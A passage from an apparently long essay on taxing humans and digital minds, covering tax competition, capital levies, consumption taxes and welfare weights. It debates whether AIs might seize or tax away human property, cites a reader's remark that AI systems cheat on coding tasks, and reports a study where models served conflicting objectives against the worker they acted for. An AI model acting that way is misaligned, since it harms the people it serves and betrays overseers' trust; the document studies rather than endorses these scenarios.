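In the Keen row, each country has a human base of 100 and a digital base of 100, and would tax humans at 40% and digital minds at 10% if it could set separate rates. *Preferential tax regimes with asymmetric countries* (Bucovetsky and Haufler, 2006) gives formulas for this kind of competition. When the two bases are equal in size, the single rate is twice the product of the separate rates divided by their sum. Here that is 16%, much closer to the digital rate than to the human rate. Compared with separate rates, humans in each country pay 24 less in tax and the government collects 18 less in total. Bucovetsky and Haufler also found that a single rate lowers both countries' revenue when one country is larger than the other, which matters because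 small countries make the most use of special rates.

In the Janeba and Peters row, one country has a human base of 100 and the other has 20. A digital base of 50 goes wherever the rate is lower, but shuts down if the rate exceeds 20%. The first country earns 40 by taxing its humans at 40%, and would earn at most 30 if it cut its rate enough to attract the digital minds. It therefore leaves them to the second country, which earns 14 by taxing both humans and digital minds at 20%, instead of 8 from humans alone. The rule helps only the second country's humans, whose tax rate falls from 40% to 20%.

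Wilson's case is the best for humans as a group. Each country has a human base of 100, and a single digital base of 100 goes to whichever country sets the lower tax rate. The rates vary between 20% and 40%, and digital minds pay the tax that humans save. But this result depends on humans being unable to move at all. When Wilson let the less mobile base move a little, separate rates for the two bases raised more revenue, as Keen had found.

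Janeba and Smart (2001), in *Is Targeted Tax Competition Less Harmful Than Its Remedies?*, explained the disagreement with a more general model. If neither tax base shrinks when all governments raise their rates together, any limit on the gap between rates reduces revenue. If the heavily taxed base is immobile, a small reduction in the gap raises revenue, because governments have already set that base's rate at the level that brings in the most money. Lowering that rate slightly loses almost no revenue, while slightly raising the rate on the mobile base brings in more. If the lightly taxed base is the immobile one, narrowing the gap reduces revenue.

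The conditions that favour narrowing the gap between tax rates don't hold for bare land. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, so raising the rate brings in more revenue until the government takes all the rent, and any cut loses revenue. If all countries taxed digital minds more, people would make fewer copies, so the higher tax would bring in little extra revenue to make up the loss. A single rate for land and digital wages would therefore probably raise less than separate rates.

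Such a rule might not even help human landowners, because equal treatment helps humans only if digital minds bear a good part of the tax charged on them. These models assume that a tax on one base does not affect the other, but in the subsistence example a tax on digital workers reduces land rent. Suppose a single-rate rule forced that country to replace its tax on rent with an equal tax on wages and rent. A 10% rate would raise about the same revenue, 26.8. Employers would have to pay 1.11 per worker for each to take home 1, the number of workers would drop to 193, and landowners would lose 33.5. Landowners would be better off with a special rate of 33% on rent and no tax on wages.

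Governments might choose a single rate without any agreement. In *The Gains from Preferential Tax Regimes Reconsidered*, Gaigné and Wooton (2010) modelled firms that compete for customers in two countries and pay to ship goods between them. When shipping is expensive, a firm that moves to the low-tax country faces more rivals there and pays more to reach its customers in the other country. Lower taxes therefore attract few firms, and governments tax all firms alike. When shipping is cheap, governments give mobile firms a lower rate, sometimes even though both countries would do better with a single rate. Digital work costs almost nothing to send abroad, which points towards separate rates. But Gaigné and Wooton found that a single rate is more likely when mobile firms make up a large part of the economy, as firms run by digital minds probably would.

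### What governments have done

Ireland used to tax profits in manufacturing and financial services at 10% and most other profits at 24%, largely to attract multinational companies. Janeba and Smart describe how pressure from the European Union led it to adopt a general rate of 12.5%. As Keen's model predicts, the new rate was close to the lower of the old ones, although one country's experience cannot show what happened to revenue across Europe. Other governments also came under pressure. In 2000, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, identified 47 preferential regimes among its members. By 2010, it reported that all but one had been abolished, amended or found to be harmless.

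*The Taxing Deed of Globalization* (Egger, Nigai and Strecker, 2019) provides the most direct evidence on mobile and immobile workers. Between 1980 and 1993, greater openness to trade and migration led OECD countries to tax high earners progressively more. After 1994, globalisation instead raised taxes on the labour income of the middle class and reduced the tax burden of the top 1% of workers by 0.59 to 1.45 percentage points.

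The 2016 working version of *The Taxing Deed of Globalization*, by Egger, Nigai and Strecker, describes the method in detail. They collected the income tax rules of 252 countries and territories and used them to calculate what a single man would owe at each of 100 points on the income scale. The main analysis covered 65 large economies from 1980 to 2007. Because taxes can themselves affect trade and migration, simply comparing open and closed countries would be misleading. They therefore used patterns of trade and migration to estimate how hard it was for goods and people to cross each country's borders, and used this estimate to isolate changes in openness that taxes had not caused. They also recalculated the taxes after removing the estimated effect of globalisation on wages. The results barely changed, which suggests that they reflected governments rewriting their tax laws, rather than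 just wage growth pushing people into higher tax bands.

The same draft looked at American states between 2000 and 2007. States cut taxes for roughly the top 6% of earners where more people moved in and out. A 1% increase in this movement reduced the top earners' state tax rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Once federal income tax was included, only the top 2% still clearly benefited. People cannot avoid federal tax by moving to another state, so a large federation or a world government could limit the advantage digital minds get from moving.

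However, the calculations rest on estimated wages. For most countries, Egger and colleagues had only the average wage and a measure of inequality, so they had to assume the shape of the rest of the distribution. Detailed surveys gave similar results but covered only 77 combinations of country and year in the later period. The effect of migration at the very top could not be measured precisely, so the international result there relies mainly on trade. The draft put the cut for the top 1% at about 1.5 points, near the upper end of the published range. Egger, Nigai and Strecker (2016) summarized the work in *The impact of globalisation on tax structures in OECD countries* and reported no effect outside the OECD.

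The study supports the prediction that governments shift taxes onto people who are less likely to leave, but the shift was small. The top 1% still paid much higher average rates than the median worker in 2007. The study also concerned wages, which retired humans would not have. To shift taxes onto them in the same way, a government would have to tax land, wealth or spending.

Some governments have gone further and legislated special tax rates for mobile people. Since 1991, Denmark has let highly paid foreigners who move there pay a flat rate for a limited period, originally up to three years, instead of its ordinary progressive income tax. In a 2014 study, Henrik Kleven and three co-authors compared foreigners who earned just enough to qualify with those who earned slightly too little. The scheme doubled the number of highly paid foreigners relative to the group just below the threshold,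 which implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 2. The formula for movers used earlier then implies that a revenue-maximising government would tax such people at no more than 33% to 40%. Part of Denmark's gain came at the expense of the countries that these workers left or would otherwise have chosen.

A digital legislature could offer a similar rate to newly arrived digital minds. Its own digital citizens would then have a reason to leave and return as foreigners, perhaps by starting a copy from a file stored abroad. To prevent this, the legislature would have to decide whether a copy counts as a new person. If it instead extended the lower rate to all digital minds, humans would pay a higher rate even though the legislature had never voted for one.

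Taxes on capital have not disappeared, despite the prediction that competition would drive them to zero. *Can Capital Income Taxes Survive in Open Economies?* considers several explanations. Some governments used capital controls to stop money from leaving. Governments also gave companies credit for taxes paid abroad, which may have helped to coordinate rates. If a company's home country taxes its worldwide profits at 30% and gives credit for foreign tax, another country can tax the profits earned there at 20% without raising the company's total tax, because the home country then collects only 10% on those profits. Sharing information within a small group of countries is less effective, since investors can move their money outside the group.

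In many developing countries, effective tax rates on capital have risen since the 1990s, from low levels. Trade helped large, formally registered companies grow, and tax authorities can monitor these more easily than small firms that keep no books. Visibility can therefore increase what a government is able to collect even as mobility reduces it. Digital minds may be very mobile, but many would run in large data centres that are easy to find.

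Tax credits could make digital minds easier to tax too. A country could tax its digital citizens wherever they ran and credit them for any tax they paid to the country hosting them. Host countries could then tax them up to the home country's rate without driving them away. This would work best if most digital minds came from a few large countries that all used this system. It would also partly protect human landowners in the host countries, because digital workers who would owe the tax anywhere have no reason to demand higher wages to cover it.

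## Taxing wealth that already exists, and the promise not to do it again

A legislature that already takes most of the rent from land, and cannot tax digital workers without driving them away, can still tax shares and other savings. The Danish evidence showed that owners respond to an annual wealth tax if they have time, but much of that response is saving less in future. Saving less in future does not reduce a one-off tax on wealth that people have already built up, called a capital levy, so such a levy can look as efficient as a tax on land.

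If the legislature votes this morning to collect 20% of whatever each human owned at midnight, a retired human who owned shares worth 1,000 owes 200 whether she sells the shares, spends the money or emigrates. She has no reason to rearrange her affairs, so there is no deadweight loss, but only if she did not see the levy coming and does not expect another. Fast-thinking legislators could easily surprise her, but they would find it harder to convince anyone that they will never do it again.

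### Heavy taxes at first, then none

In the mid-1980s the economists Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley separately asked how a government should tax capital over the very long run. Both concluded that the tax on capital income should eventually fall to zero, however high it started. An early tax works like a levy because it falls mostly on wealth people have already accumulated, while a later tax falls on wealth they have yet to save and does more damage the further ahead they plan.

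The tax does damage because its effect compounds. If investments return 5% a year and the government takes 40% of the return, savers keep 3%. Over ten years, 100 grows to 134 instead of 163, so whatever the saver buys at the end effectively costs 21% more. Over thirty years, it grows to 243 instead of 432, equivalent to a 78% tax on the purchase. Ramsey's reasoning does not generally justify taxing a meal in thirty years so much more heavily than a meal next year.

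In an economy like Hanson's, this would happen within months. After one year, a 40% tax on investment returns of 100% a month would leave an investor with about 7% of what she would have had without the tax. A digital legislature would therefore have a stronger reason than any present government to prefer a single levy to a permanent tax on investment income.

Judd's model is more relevant to humans because its workers save nothing and its capitalists live off their property, as retired humans would. He argued that the long-run tax on capital should be zero even if the government cares only about the workers, since more capital means higher wages.

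In 2020 Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed that this conclusion does not follow from Judd's own model, because it depends on how owners react to a lower return. An owner who wants exactly 50 to spend later needs to invest 25 if she expects her investments to double, but 40 if she expects a tax to cut their growth to 25%. If owners react this way, a government that cares only about workers can gain by announcing high future taxes, because owners save more now.

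Straub and Werning proved that if lower returns make owners save more, the best long-run tax in Judd's model is positive and substantial. If lower returns make owners save less, the best tax does fall to zero, but it may first stay high for centuries. In Chamley's model, which puts a ceiling on the tax rate, the best rate may stay at the ceiling forever.

Standard theory therefore does not imply that heavy taxation of humans would be temporary. A legislature that gave no weight to their welfare might want to tax their wealth heavily for as long as they had any. Digital minds can save for themselves, so the legislature would also have less reason for restraint than the government in Judd's model, which needs the capitalists to keep saving because nobody else does.

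### Why savers might not believe the promise

Chamley and Judd assumed that a government can announce a plan and keep to it. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why people might not believe the announcement. The government's best plan can stop being the best one after people have acted on it. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, so it says that it will not pay for flood defences there. People know that protecting the houses will be worth the cost once they are standing, so they build anyway.

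A capital levy has the same weakness. The legislature promises not to tax capital again, so that people will save. Ten years later their new savings are existing wealth too, and the argument for the first levy applies equally well to a second.

Stanley Fischer analyzed the problem in 1980 with a two-period model. Households save in the first period, and in the second a government that wants only what is best for them taxes wages and capital to pay for public services. Before households save, the government would like to promise them a moderate tax on capital. Once they have saved, it does better to tax capital first, because the capital already exists and a tax on wages discourages work. Households foresee this and save too little, so they end up worse off than if the government had been bound by its promise.

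The fear of a levy deters investment much as an annual tax does. An investor who needs a return of 5% a year, and sees a 10% chance each year of losing 20% of her wealth, will invest only in projects that return at least 7.1%. Very fast growth weakens this effect. If wealth doubles every month, an owner makes up for a 20% levy with less than ten days' growth. One levy a year might barely deter digital savers in such an economy, though a weekly levy would take more than they gained.

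In a 1990 survey of capital levies, Barry Eichengreen found that most had failed, often because long political debates gave owners time to move their money. The main success was in Japan under American occupation after the Second World War, where rates reached 90% on the largest fortunes. Japanese households later saved unusually large shares of their incomes. They may have thought the levy was unlikely to be repeated because it resulted from a lost war, but so much else changed in Japan that its effect on saving is hard to isolate. Like the Japanese owners, humans under a digital legislature would have little power to delay the tax.

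### A consumption tax as a hidden levy

A legislature can also tax existing wealth without passing anything called a levy. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at the rate

τ/(1 + τ)

This follows from the fact that people can spend only what they own and what they earn. Over a lifetime, with future amounts converted into today's money,

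(1 + τ) × purchases = initial wealth + wages

where purchases are valued before tax. Dividing both sides by 1 + τ cuts the buying power of wealth and of wages by the same fraction. At a tax rate of 25%, that fraction is a fifth. A retired human with no wages and shares worth 1,000 can buy goods worth 800. If she waits until the shares have doubled, she can buy goods worth 1,600 instead of 2,000, so she neither gains nor loses by waiting.

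An unexpected increase in the rate is a new levy on everyone who has saved. If the rate rises from 25% to 50%, her original 1,000 buys goods worth 667 instead of 800, a loss of a sixth of her remaining buying power. People who expect an increase will buy what they can beforehand. A legislature that has raised the rate once by surprise therefore faces Fischer's problem again.

A government that wants to tax humans can do so through a consumption tax without having to find or value their shares, which is a large advantage over an open levy. Someone who has hidden a portfolio from the tax authorities still pays when she spends the money at home. The disadvantage is that the revenue arrives slowly. If the owner of the 1,000 buys goods worth 10 a year, a 25% tax collects 2.5 in the first year, whereas the equivalent levy would collect 200 at once.

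Digital minds might escape much of such a tax if their employers rent their hardware as an untaxed business input, since they may buy little else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), argues that AIs do not consume in the ordinary sense. He objects that the economist Tyler Cowen's ideas for raising revenue, such as taxing health care and well-located homes, would tax humans but not AIs. A single rate for everybody could then work almost like a levy on human savings. But digital minds who owned shares and meant to spend them on taxed goods would lose the same fraction as humans.

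Inflation is a cruder method. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog post *Chalmers Reply #2* suggested that hyperinflation could make all inherited wealth disappear. If prices rose tenfold, a bond that pays a fixed sum would lose 90% of its buying power. But shares and land would probably keep much of theirs, because profits and rents tend to rise with prices. Humans who had avoided risky investments would therefore lose the most.

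### Would digital savers fear that they were next?

If a levy falls on humans alone, investment may fall little even if humans lose confidence and save less. If they held only 5% of society's wealth, digital savers could supply most of the capital. Those digital savers will go on saving if they believe that only humans are at risk, but investment will fall if they think their own wealth may be taxed next.

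Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would have reason to fear the consequences of seizing human property, because an AI with property relies on the rules that protect it. If AIs take human property, each of them has to wonder whose property will be taken next. Even an AI whose own property is never touched will find less to buy, because others will work and invest less. Assadi was writing about AIs who might seize everything humans own, by force if necessary, but his reasoning also applies to taking property by vote.

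Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason nobody tries to seize the property is that doing so would destroy trust in property rights everywhere.

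In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan was not convinced by the comparison. He can picture himself in an Alaskan's position, but AIs who did all the useful work would have little in common with humans who did none. Property rights encourage people to invest and produce, and taking property from owners who produce nothing might not discourage those who do produce.

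Assadi also cites Russia's economic collapse after 1917, but this is weak evidence about the effects of a levy on retired shareholders. The Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. However, the Bolsheviks took property from the people who were running the farms and factories, and did so during a civil war. A levy on retired shareholders would leave the same managers running the factories.

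His better answer to Filan is that AIs will also become obsolete. He imagines weak, medium and strong AIs who all work for a living after humans have stopped. The weak ones can see that newer models will eventually replace them, leaving them with savings and no useful skills, like the humans, so they would be unwise to establish a rule that idle owners lose their property.

This answer holds only if AI progress continues and old AIs fall behind instead of being upgraded. Filan pointed out that AIs may be easier to upgrade than humans, because engineers can record their training data and inspect their artificial neurons. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded as well, perhaps by becoming emulations. Upgrading would keep some humans from becoming obsolete, but it would not protect the property of those who stayed biological.

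### How large the fear would have to be

Suppose humans hold 10% of society's wealth, and the legislature takes all of it and shares it among digital minds in proportion to what they already own. Each digital mind would become about 11% richer, but it would also face a greater chance that some later majority takes 90% of its own wealth. The table gives rough estimates of how much that chance has to rise before a digital mind would do better to vote against the seizure.

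| Human share of all wealth | Digital mind that cares only about its average wealth | Cautious digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 percentage points | 4.6 percentage points |
| 1% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |

The cautious mind dislikes losing half its wealth as much as it likes doubling it. The calculation leaves out any damage to the wider economy. Including that damage would make both minds more reluctant.

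Humans become safer as their share of wealth shrinks, because there is less to gain from taking it. Caution among digital minds also protects humans, but mainly against total confiscation. If humans hold 10% of wealth, the legislature takes only 20% of it, and digital minds risk a similar 20% levy, then a risk-neutral digital mind would accept a rise of up to 10.9 percentage points in the chance of that levy. A cautious one would accept almost as much, 9.8 points. Digital minds' fear of being taxed next therefore protects humans less against moderate taxes than against the seizures Assadi had in mind.

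The danger rises more if power is likely to change hands. A digital mind has little to fear from the precedent if it expects to stay in the majority for ever, and much more if it expects new models, rival companies or changing alliances to push it out. Assadi therefore has to assume that power among digital minds will stay unsettled. Someone who expects a stable digital majority can expect it to set the precedent without assuming that its members are reckless.

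The table also assumes that the voters own something, but ems on subsistence wages would have few savings. Suppose that 100 digital minds own 90 units of wealth, all of it held by ten of them, and humans own another 10. If the legislature takes the humans' 10 units and divides them equally among the digital minds, the 90 poor minds would vote in favour, because each gains 0.1 and has nothing else that a later majority could take. The ten rich minds would become only about 1% richer and might reasonably oppose the plan, but the poor minds would outvote them.

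Giving digital minds the right to own property is thus not enough to make them defend it. Assadi hopes that AIs with rights would have "more to lose than their chains", but only those who manage to save would. Poor digital voters might still resist a levy if they expected to lose their jobs when investment fell. They would have to consider the whole economy, not just their own holdings, and believe that investors were frightened.

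### Drawing the line around humans

The argument fails if AIs can adopt a different rule that protects their own property and leaves humans out. Assadi considers three possibilities.

A single superintelligence that controlled everything would need no property rules, because it would have nobody left to trade with. Assadi thinks one could arise only if AI software improved itself extremely fast while the supply of chips stayed fixed. He puts the chance of such rapid self-improvement at 5% to 10%.

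AIs might instead reserve property for those who are exceptionally good at coordinating. Assadi doubts that AIs would coordinate that well. Even rational parties fail to reach agreements when they cannot safely reveal what they know or commit to future actions. AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a bargain, but one of them might hide a back door in it. Differences in organisation also do not usually lead to theft among parties who share a legal system. For example, a man selling ice cream on a beach keeps his property even though Amazon is far better organised than he is.

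These difficulties would hinder a revolt much more than a tax, because a legislature already solves most of the coordination problem. Digital minds would only have to vote for the tax, without having to trust one another to attack at the same moment. Once a majority has voted for it, the tax authority can collect from everyone.

That leaves property rights for AIs simply because they are AIs. Assadi replies that people can divide the world in countless ways, and few of these divisions lead to war. He sees no reason why conflicts should be between AIs and humans rather than between mixed groups. He thinks denying AIs rights would itself make the division prominent, as slavery did in Haiti, whose ruler ordered the killing of the French in 1804. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also favour legal rights for AIs, because many small trades with humans would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.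 But Assadi notes that their proposal assumes AIs want to buy human labour, and retired humans would not be selling any.

Assadi's historical cases give mixed support. When the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and drove them from their land, other tribes found American offers harder to trust, and the wars that followed were costly. But those who lost trust were Native Americans, as the victims were. Assadi does not report that white landowners, who correspond to digital savers, became less confident of keeping their own farms.

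He also recalls Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who at first supported Hitler and became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry. In that case the targeted group did grow, because officials could define it more broadly. "Biological human" seems harder to broaden, since a mind either runs on computing hardware or does not. An em might still worry if it had living human relatives, or owned shares in a company with them.

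Whether digital savers feared a second levy would depend largely on the reason legislators gave for the first. If legislators taxed humans for being biological, digital savers could feel fairly safe. A levy on people who do no work would alarm any digital mind that hoped to stop working or expected to become obsolete. Legislators might instead openly follow standard theory and argue that existing wealth is efficient to tax because people can't undo past saving. That would give digital savers the most reason to fear a second levy, since the argument applies equally to their wealth.

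### Ruin by a tax that applies to everyone

Legislators who cared nothing for humans would not need to distinguish them from digital minds in law. They could tax land, property or even matter at rates that productive digital minds could afford and humans could not. A human's flat might have room for several hundred racks of servers, and the tax on the land would reflect what those servers could earn there. A tax on matter would be harsher still, because a human body contains about 13 kilograms of carbon that the person needs to stay alive.

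A land tax would have to be extreme to ruin someone who owns a valuable site. If the site could earn 50,000 a month and the tax takes 80% of that, the owner cannot afford to stay, but she can let it to a server company, keep 10,000 and live somewhere cheaper. She is in serious trouble only if the tax takes nearly all the rent or there is nowhere cheaper to go. Humans who own no land are more exposed, because they have to outbid server companies for somewhere to live and receive none of the rent.

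The usual reply is that if the most productive minds tax humans out of existence, a majority could then do the same to some group of digital minds. The slowest would be the next who could not pay. A group that would gain from such a scheme will not necessarily carry it out, and modern states tolerate small communities such as the Amish. On this view, secure property is a bargain among parties who do not know who will be strong later. They keep to it because they dislike risk, or because they gain from investment, trade and specialisation.

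However, there has to be some reason for the bargain to include humans. Young people today could vote to take everything that pensioners own, but they have reasons not to. They expect to be old themselves, they care about their parents, and pensioners have enough votes and money to make it difficult. The last of these protections would be weak in a society where humans cast 1% of the votes or less. Assadi tries to supply the first by pointing to obsolescence, which would be digital minds' equivalent of old age. The second, affection, would have to come from ties between particular humans and particular digital minds.

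### Shared law and human retirees

Hanson has argued since at least 2009 that humans could retire safely among robots. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a foreign country to retire in, where a pensioner can live among people who don't share her values as long as they respect her property. He thought humans could have a long and prosperous future on their savings if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they used with humans.

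Hanson later specified which laws mattered. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, he recommended strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. If courts enforced these contracts consistently for long enough, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining other contracts. Hanson considered this much easier than Chalmers's ideal of proving that AI systems, and every system they go on to build, will have benign values.

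A legislature can tax people without breaking a contract, though. It can require every pension fund to pay what it owes and then take 90% of each payment. Businesses could still rely on one another's promises, so the fear of unravelling would restrain a tax less than it would restrain a default. Hanson recognized part of this danger in *Prefer Law To Values*, where he noted that people in a democracy might worry about large numbers of immigrants voting to overturn the law under which the existing population prospers. Digital voters could overturn it in the same way.

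In the 2016 exchange on Econlib, Caplan objected that ems live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in a human year would be around 40%. His figures imply about a hundred generations a year, so the risk would reach 64% after two years. Keeping it to 1% a year would require a risk of about 0.01% per generation.

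This calculation treats each generation as equally dangerous. The risk would fall over time if each generation that respected human property made the next more likely to do so, which is what Hanson hopes entrenched contracts would achieve. But habits can also fade. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan expected ems to develop their own identity and social network, which would make conflict with humans more likely. An em running a thousand times as fast as a human would wait more than a week, by its own sense of time, for a human friend to finish a fifteen-minute story.

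Hanson replied that he could not offer as much reassurance as Caplan had thought. He had called the safety of human retirees only "a reasonable hope". He could say little about what would happen after the age of em, which he expected to last a year or two of human time.

### The dispute over human property in 2026

The disagreement resurfaced after the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argued that if machines replace all human labour, the people who invest most patiently will own an ever larger share of everything, and they proposed heavy taxes on wealth and inheritance. Mowshowitz accepted that this would follow from their assumptions but objected to the assumptions, especially that humans would remain the main owners of capital and that others would respect their claims indefinitely. He added that a proposal to tax wealth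 already mildly disregards those claims.

*Dos Capital* also collected blunter reactions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared human property claims against superintelligent AIs to waving a crayoned ownership notice at the sea. Oliver Habryka said that property had not historically survived changes of this size. Both were attacking the idea that ownership protects itself. Assadi instead thinks ownership survives because powerful parties need it to deal with one another.

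Mowshowitz therefore addressed that argument separately. He wrote that AIs will find it hard to do business if they cannot own property, but will end up with nearly all the capital if they can, even if nobody takes anything from humans. If humans did not lose their wealth fast enough, he would expect AIs to join together to take it while respecting one another's property. He says this has often happened to groups with great wealth and little power, but gives no examples. His prediction requires a distinction between humans and AIs clear enough for AIs to believe their own property is safe.

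*On Owning Galaxies*, another essay in the dispute, makes the more basic point that humans might not survive superintelligence, in which case their shares would be worthless to them. One reader replied that property could survive, as one of several possibilities. If AIs keep following their developers' written instructions, including instructions to obey national law, the later economy could grow out of the present one and money could keep its value. Rich people and officials would want this, and there might be too little time to organise anything different.

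Other readers doubted both parts of this claim. One pointed out that today's AI systems still cheat on programming tasks despite their instructions. Another argued that rapid technological change often lets a new elite displace the old one, as industrialists displaced aristocrats.

Reliably law-abiding AIs would protect human property only as far as the law does. An AI that would never steal shares would still help collect a levy that a legislature had properly passed, so humans facing a digital majority could still lose property through taxation.

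Timing affects that risk. Humans have the most to lose while they own most of the wealth, which is also when digital minds are least likely to control a legislature. Mowshowitz's reasoning suggests that the human share could later fall to 1% without any confiscation. A 20% levy on humans would then raise 0.2% of society's wealth. In an economy that doubles every month, ordinary growth would add that much in about two hours.

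## Whose welfare counts, and whether being human can set the rate

Deadweight loss leaves out the money taxpayers hand to the government, however badly they needed it. Legislators who want to count this loss to taxpayers need a welfare weight for each group, which is the value they put on one more unit of money in the group's hands relative to one more unit of government revenue. If the weight is 0.5, they value a unit of money half as much when the group keeps it as when the government collects it.

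### Adding weights to the rule

Suppose a government taxes a group at rate τ and thinks about raising the rate slightly. For each extra unit it would collect if nobody responded, the group loses a unit, which legislators value at g, the group's welfare weight. The tax base also shrinks, and this costs the government e × τ/(1 − τ), where e is the group's elasticity. A higher rate is worthwhile until the gain, 1 − g, equals that cost. Rearranging gives

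τ = (1 − g)/(1 − g + e)

This is the formula for a flat income tax in the work of Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, and they use the same form when a government can tax two groups separately. With the elasticities from the two-base example, 0.2 for humans and 1.8 for digital minds, it gives these rates:

| Welfare weight of the group | Rate if its elasticity is 0.2 | Rate if its elasticity is 1.8 |
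|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.05 | Subsidy of 33% | Subsidy of 3% |

If both groups have a weight of 0.5, humans pay 71% and digital minds pay 22%, as expected from the inverse-elasticity rule. If the human weight rises while the digital weight stays at 0.5, the human rate falls, and the two rates are equal when the human weight reaches about 0.94. If the human weight exceeds 1, the government should subsidize humans.

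The last row shows that when a group's elasticity is low, transfers to or from it cause little distortion. A lower elasticity therefore justifies a larger tax on the group if its weight is below 1, and a larger subsidy if its weight is above 1. Human immobility is a reason for a large tax only if legislators have already decided that they would rather have the money than leave it with humans.

A weight of 0.5 means that the government is so short of revenue that it values a unit of its own money twice as much as a unit in private hands. When a government needs less revenue, small differences between the weights matter more. In the two-base example, rates of 18% and 2% are better than equal rates only if a unit in human hands is worth less than about 1.08 units in digital hands.

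If legislators can choose any split, the best one changes quickly with the weights:

| Value of a unit in human hands, compared with one in digital hands | Best human rate | Best digital rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 or less | 20% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 18% | 2% |
| 1.08 | 14% | 6% |
| 1.16 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.36 or more | 0% | 20% |

Stiglitz's lower figure is that the value of an extra dollar falls by 1% when income rises by 1%. At that rate, humans should pay the whole tax if they are about 4% richer than digital minds, and none of it if they are about 26% poorer. An income gap of that size between two groups would be ordinary today. The table treats the weights as fixed, but in practice taxing humans would make them poorer and raise their weight, so legislators would stop raising their tax somewhat sooner.

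### When the taxpayer does not make the choice

The formula also assumes that taxpayers choose whatever is best for themselves. Someone who works exactly as much as she wants loses almost nothing by working one hour less, so her response to a slightly higher tax reduces government revenue but does not harm her further.

This reasoning fails if the taxpayer doesn't make the choice. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, studied taxpayers who let an AI agent decide how much they work. They constructed pairs of economies with identical incomes and responses to tax, but in which a tax rise affected welfare differently. A higher tax can help users whose agents make them work too much, because it reduces their hours, but it does further harm to users whose agents make them work too little. A government that sees only incomes cannot tell which is happening.

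Five AI models chose working hours for imaginary workers in 4,500 runs. When told to serve the worker, the models picked the option that scored highest for the worker in essentially every run. When the instructions included a conflicting objective, Claude still mostly picked that option, GLM mostly chose lower incomes than were best for the worker, and GPT-mini mostly chose higher ones.

A digital mind that a company owns could be in the same position as these workers. If the company runs it for longer than the mind would choose, a tax that leads the company to run it less shrinks the tax base and makes the mind better off. An elasticity of 1.8 would look like a reason to keep the tax low, even though part of the response would benefit the mind. The problem could arise with humans too, if AI advisers managed their savings and earned fees for keeping the money invested.

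### Where the weights come from

For income that does not respond to tax, such as ground rent, e is zero and the formula gives a rate of 100% for any weight below 1. The only limit is that the weight may rise as the tax takes more, and how it rises depends on what legislators think people deserve.

Saez and Stantcheva work through this case. A utilitarian government wants the largest possible sum of welfare. If everybody gets the same satisfaction from the same spending, and each extra unit gives less than the one before, it takes all fixed income and shares it out equally. A libertarian government holds that people are entitled to what they own and become more deserving as it takes more from them, so it redistributes nothing. Between the two are governments that consider both what people have left and what they have paid. If a unit of tax paid makes someone as deserving as having α fewer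 units to spend, the best rate is

1/(1 + α)

When α is 1, the rate is 50%. In Saez and Stantcheva's online survey, respondents who ranked taxpayers by how much they deserved a tax break took both considerations into account. Therefore, even though land cannot shrink or leave, its tax rate could be anywhere between 0% and 100%, even before considering whether the owner is human.

Sher (2021) objects to letting weights depend on fairness in this way, for the reason given in the paper's title, *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*. Saez and Stantcheva accept that their method can be used only to evaluate small changes to an existing tax system, and not to determine which of two quite different systems is better if neither can be improved by a small change. A legislature could therefore use the method to evaluate a 5% surcharge on humans,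 but would need another way to decide whether to replace its whole tax system with a levy on humans.

### Tags and why people reject most of them

A surcharge on humans would use being human as a tag, a fixed, observable trait that a government uses to set a person's tax or benefit. The economist George Akerlof brought tags into tax theory in 1978, as a way to help people in need without high tax rates for everyone else. Suppose ten humans earn nothing and ninety digital minds earn 10 each. A grant of 5 to everyone costs 500 and requires a tax of about 56% on wages. A grant of 5 to the humans alone costs 50, and a tax of less than 6% pays for it. Under the universal grant, digital minds get much of their tax back, but they keep only 44 of every extra 100 they earn. Deadweight loss grows with the square of the tax rate, so the universal grant causes about a hundred times as much of it as the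 grant to humans alone.

Under standard theory, taxes should depend on any trait that people cannot change and that predicts how much they can earn. Mankiw and Weinzierl (2009) applied this to height in *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, using data on 1,738 white American men in their thirties. Those taller than 72 inches earned an average of $17.28 an hour, compared with $14.84 for those shorter than 70 inches. A government that maximises total welfare should therefore tax a tall man more than a short man with the same income, by about $4,500 a year at an income of $50,000.

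Mankiw and Weinzierl expected many readers to find a tax on height absurd. They wanted those readers to consider that either governments should tax height or the standard framework leaves out something people care about. Anyone who accepts the theory but dislikes a tax on being human faces the same choice.

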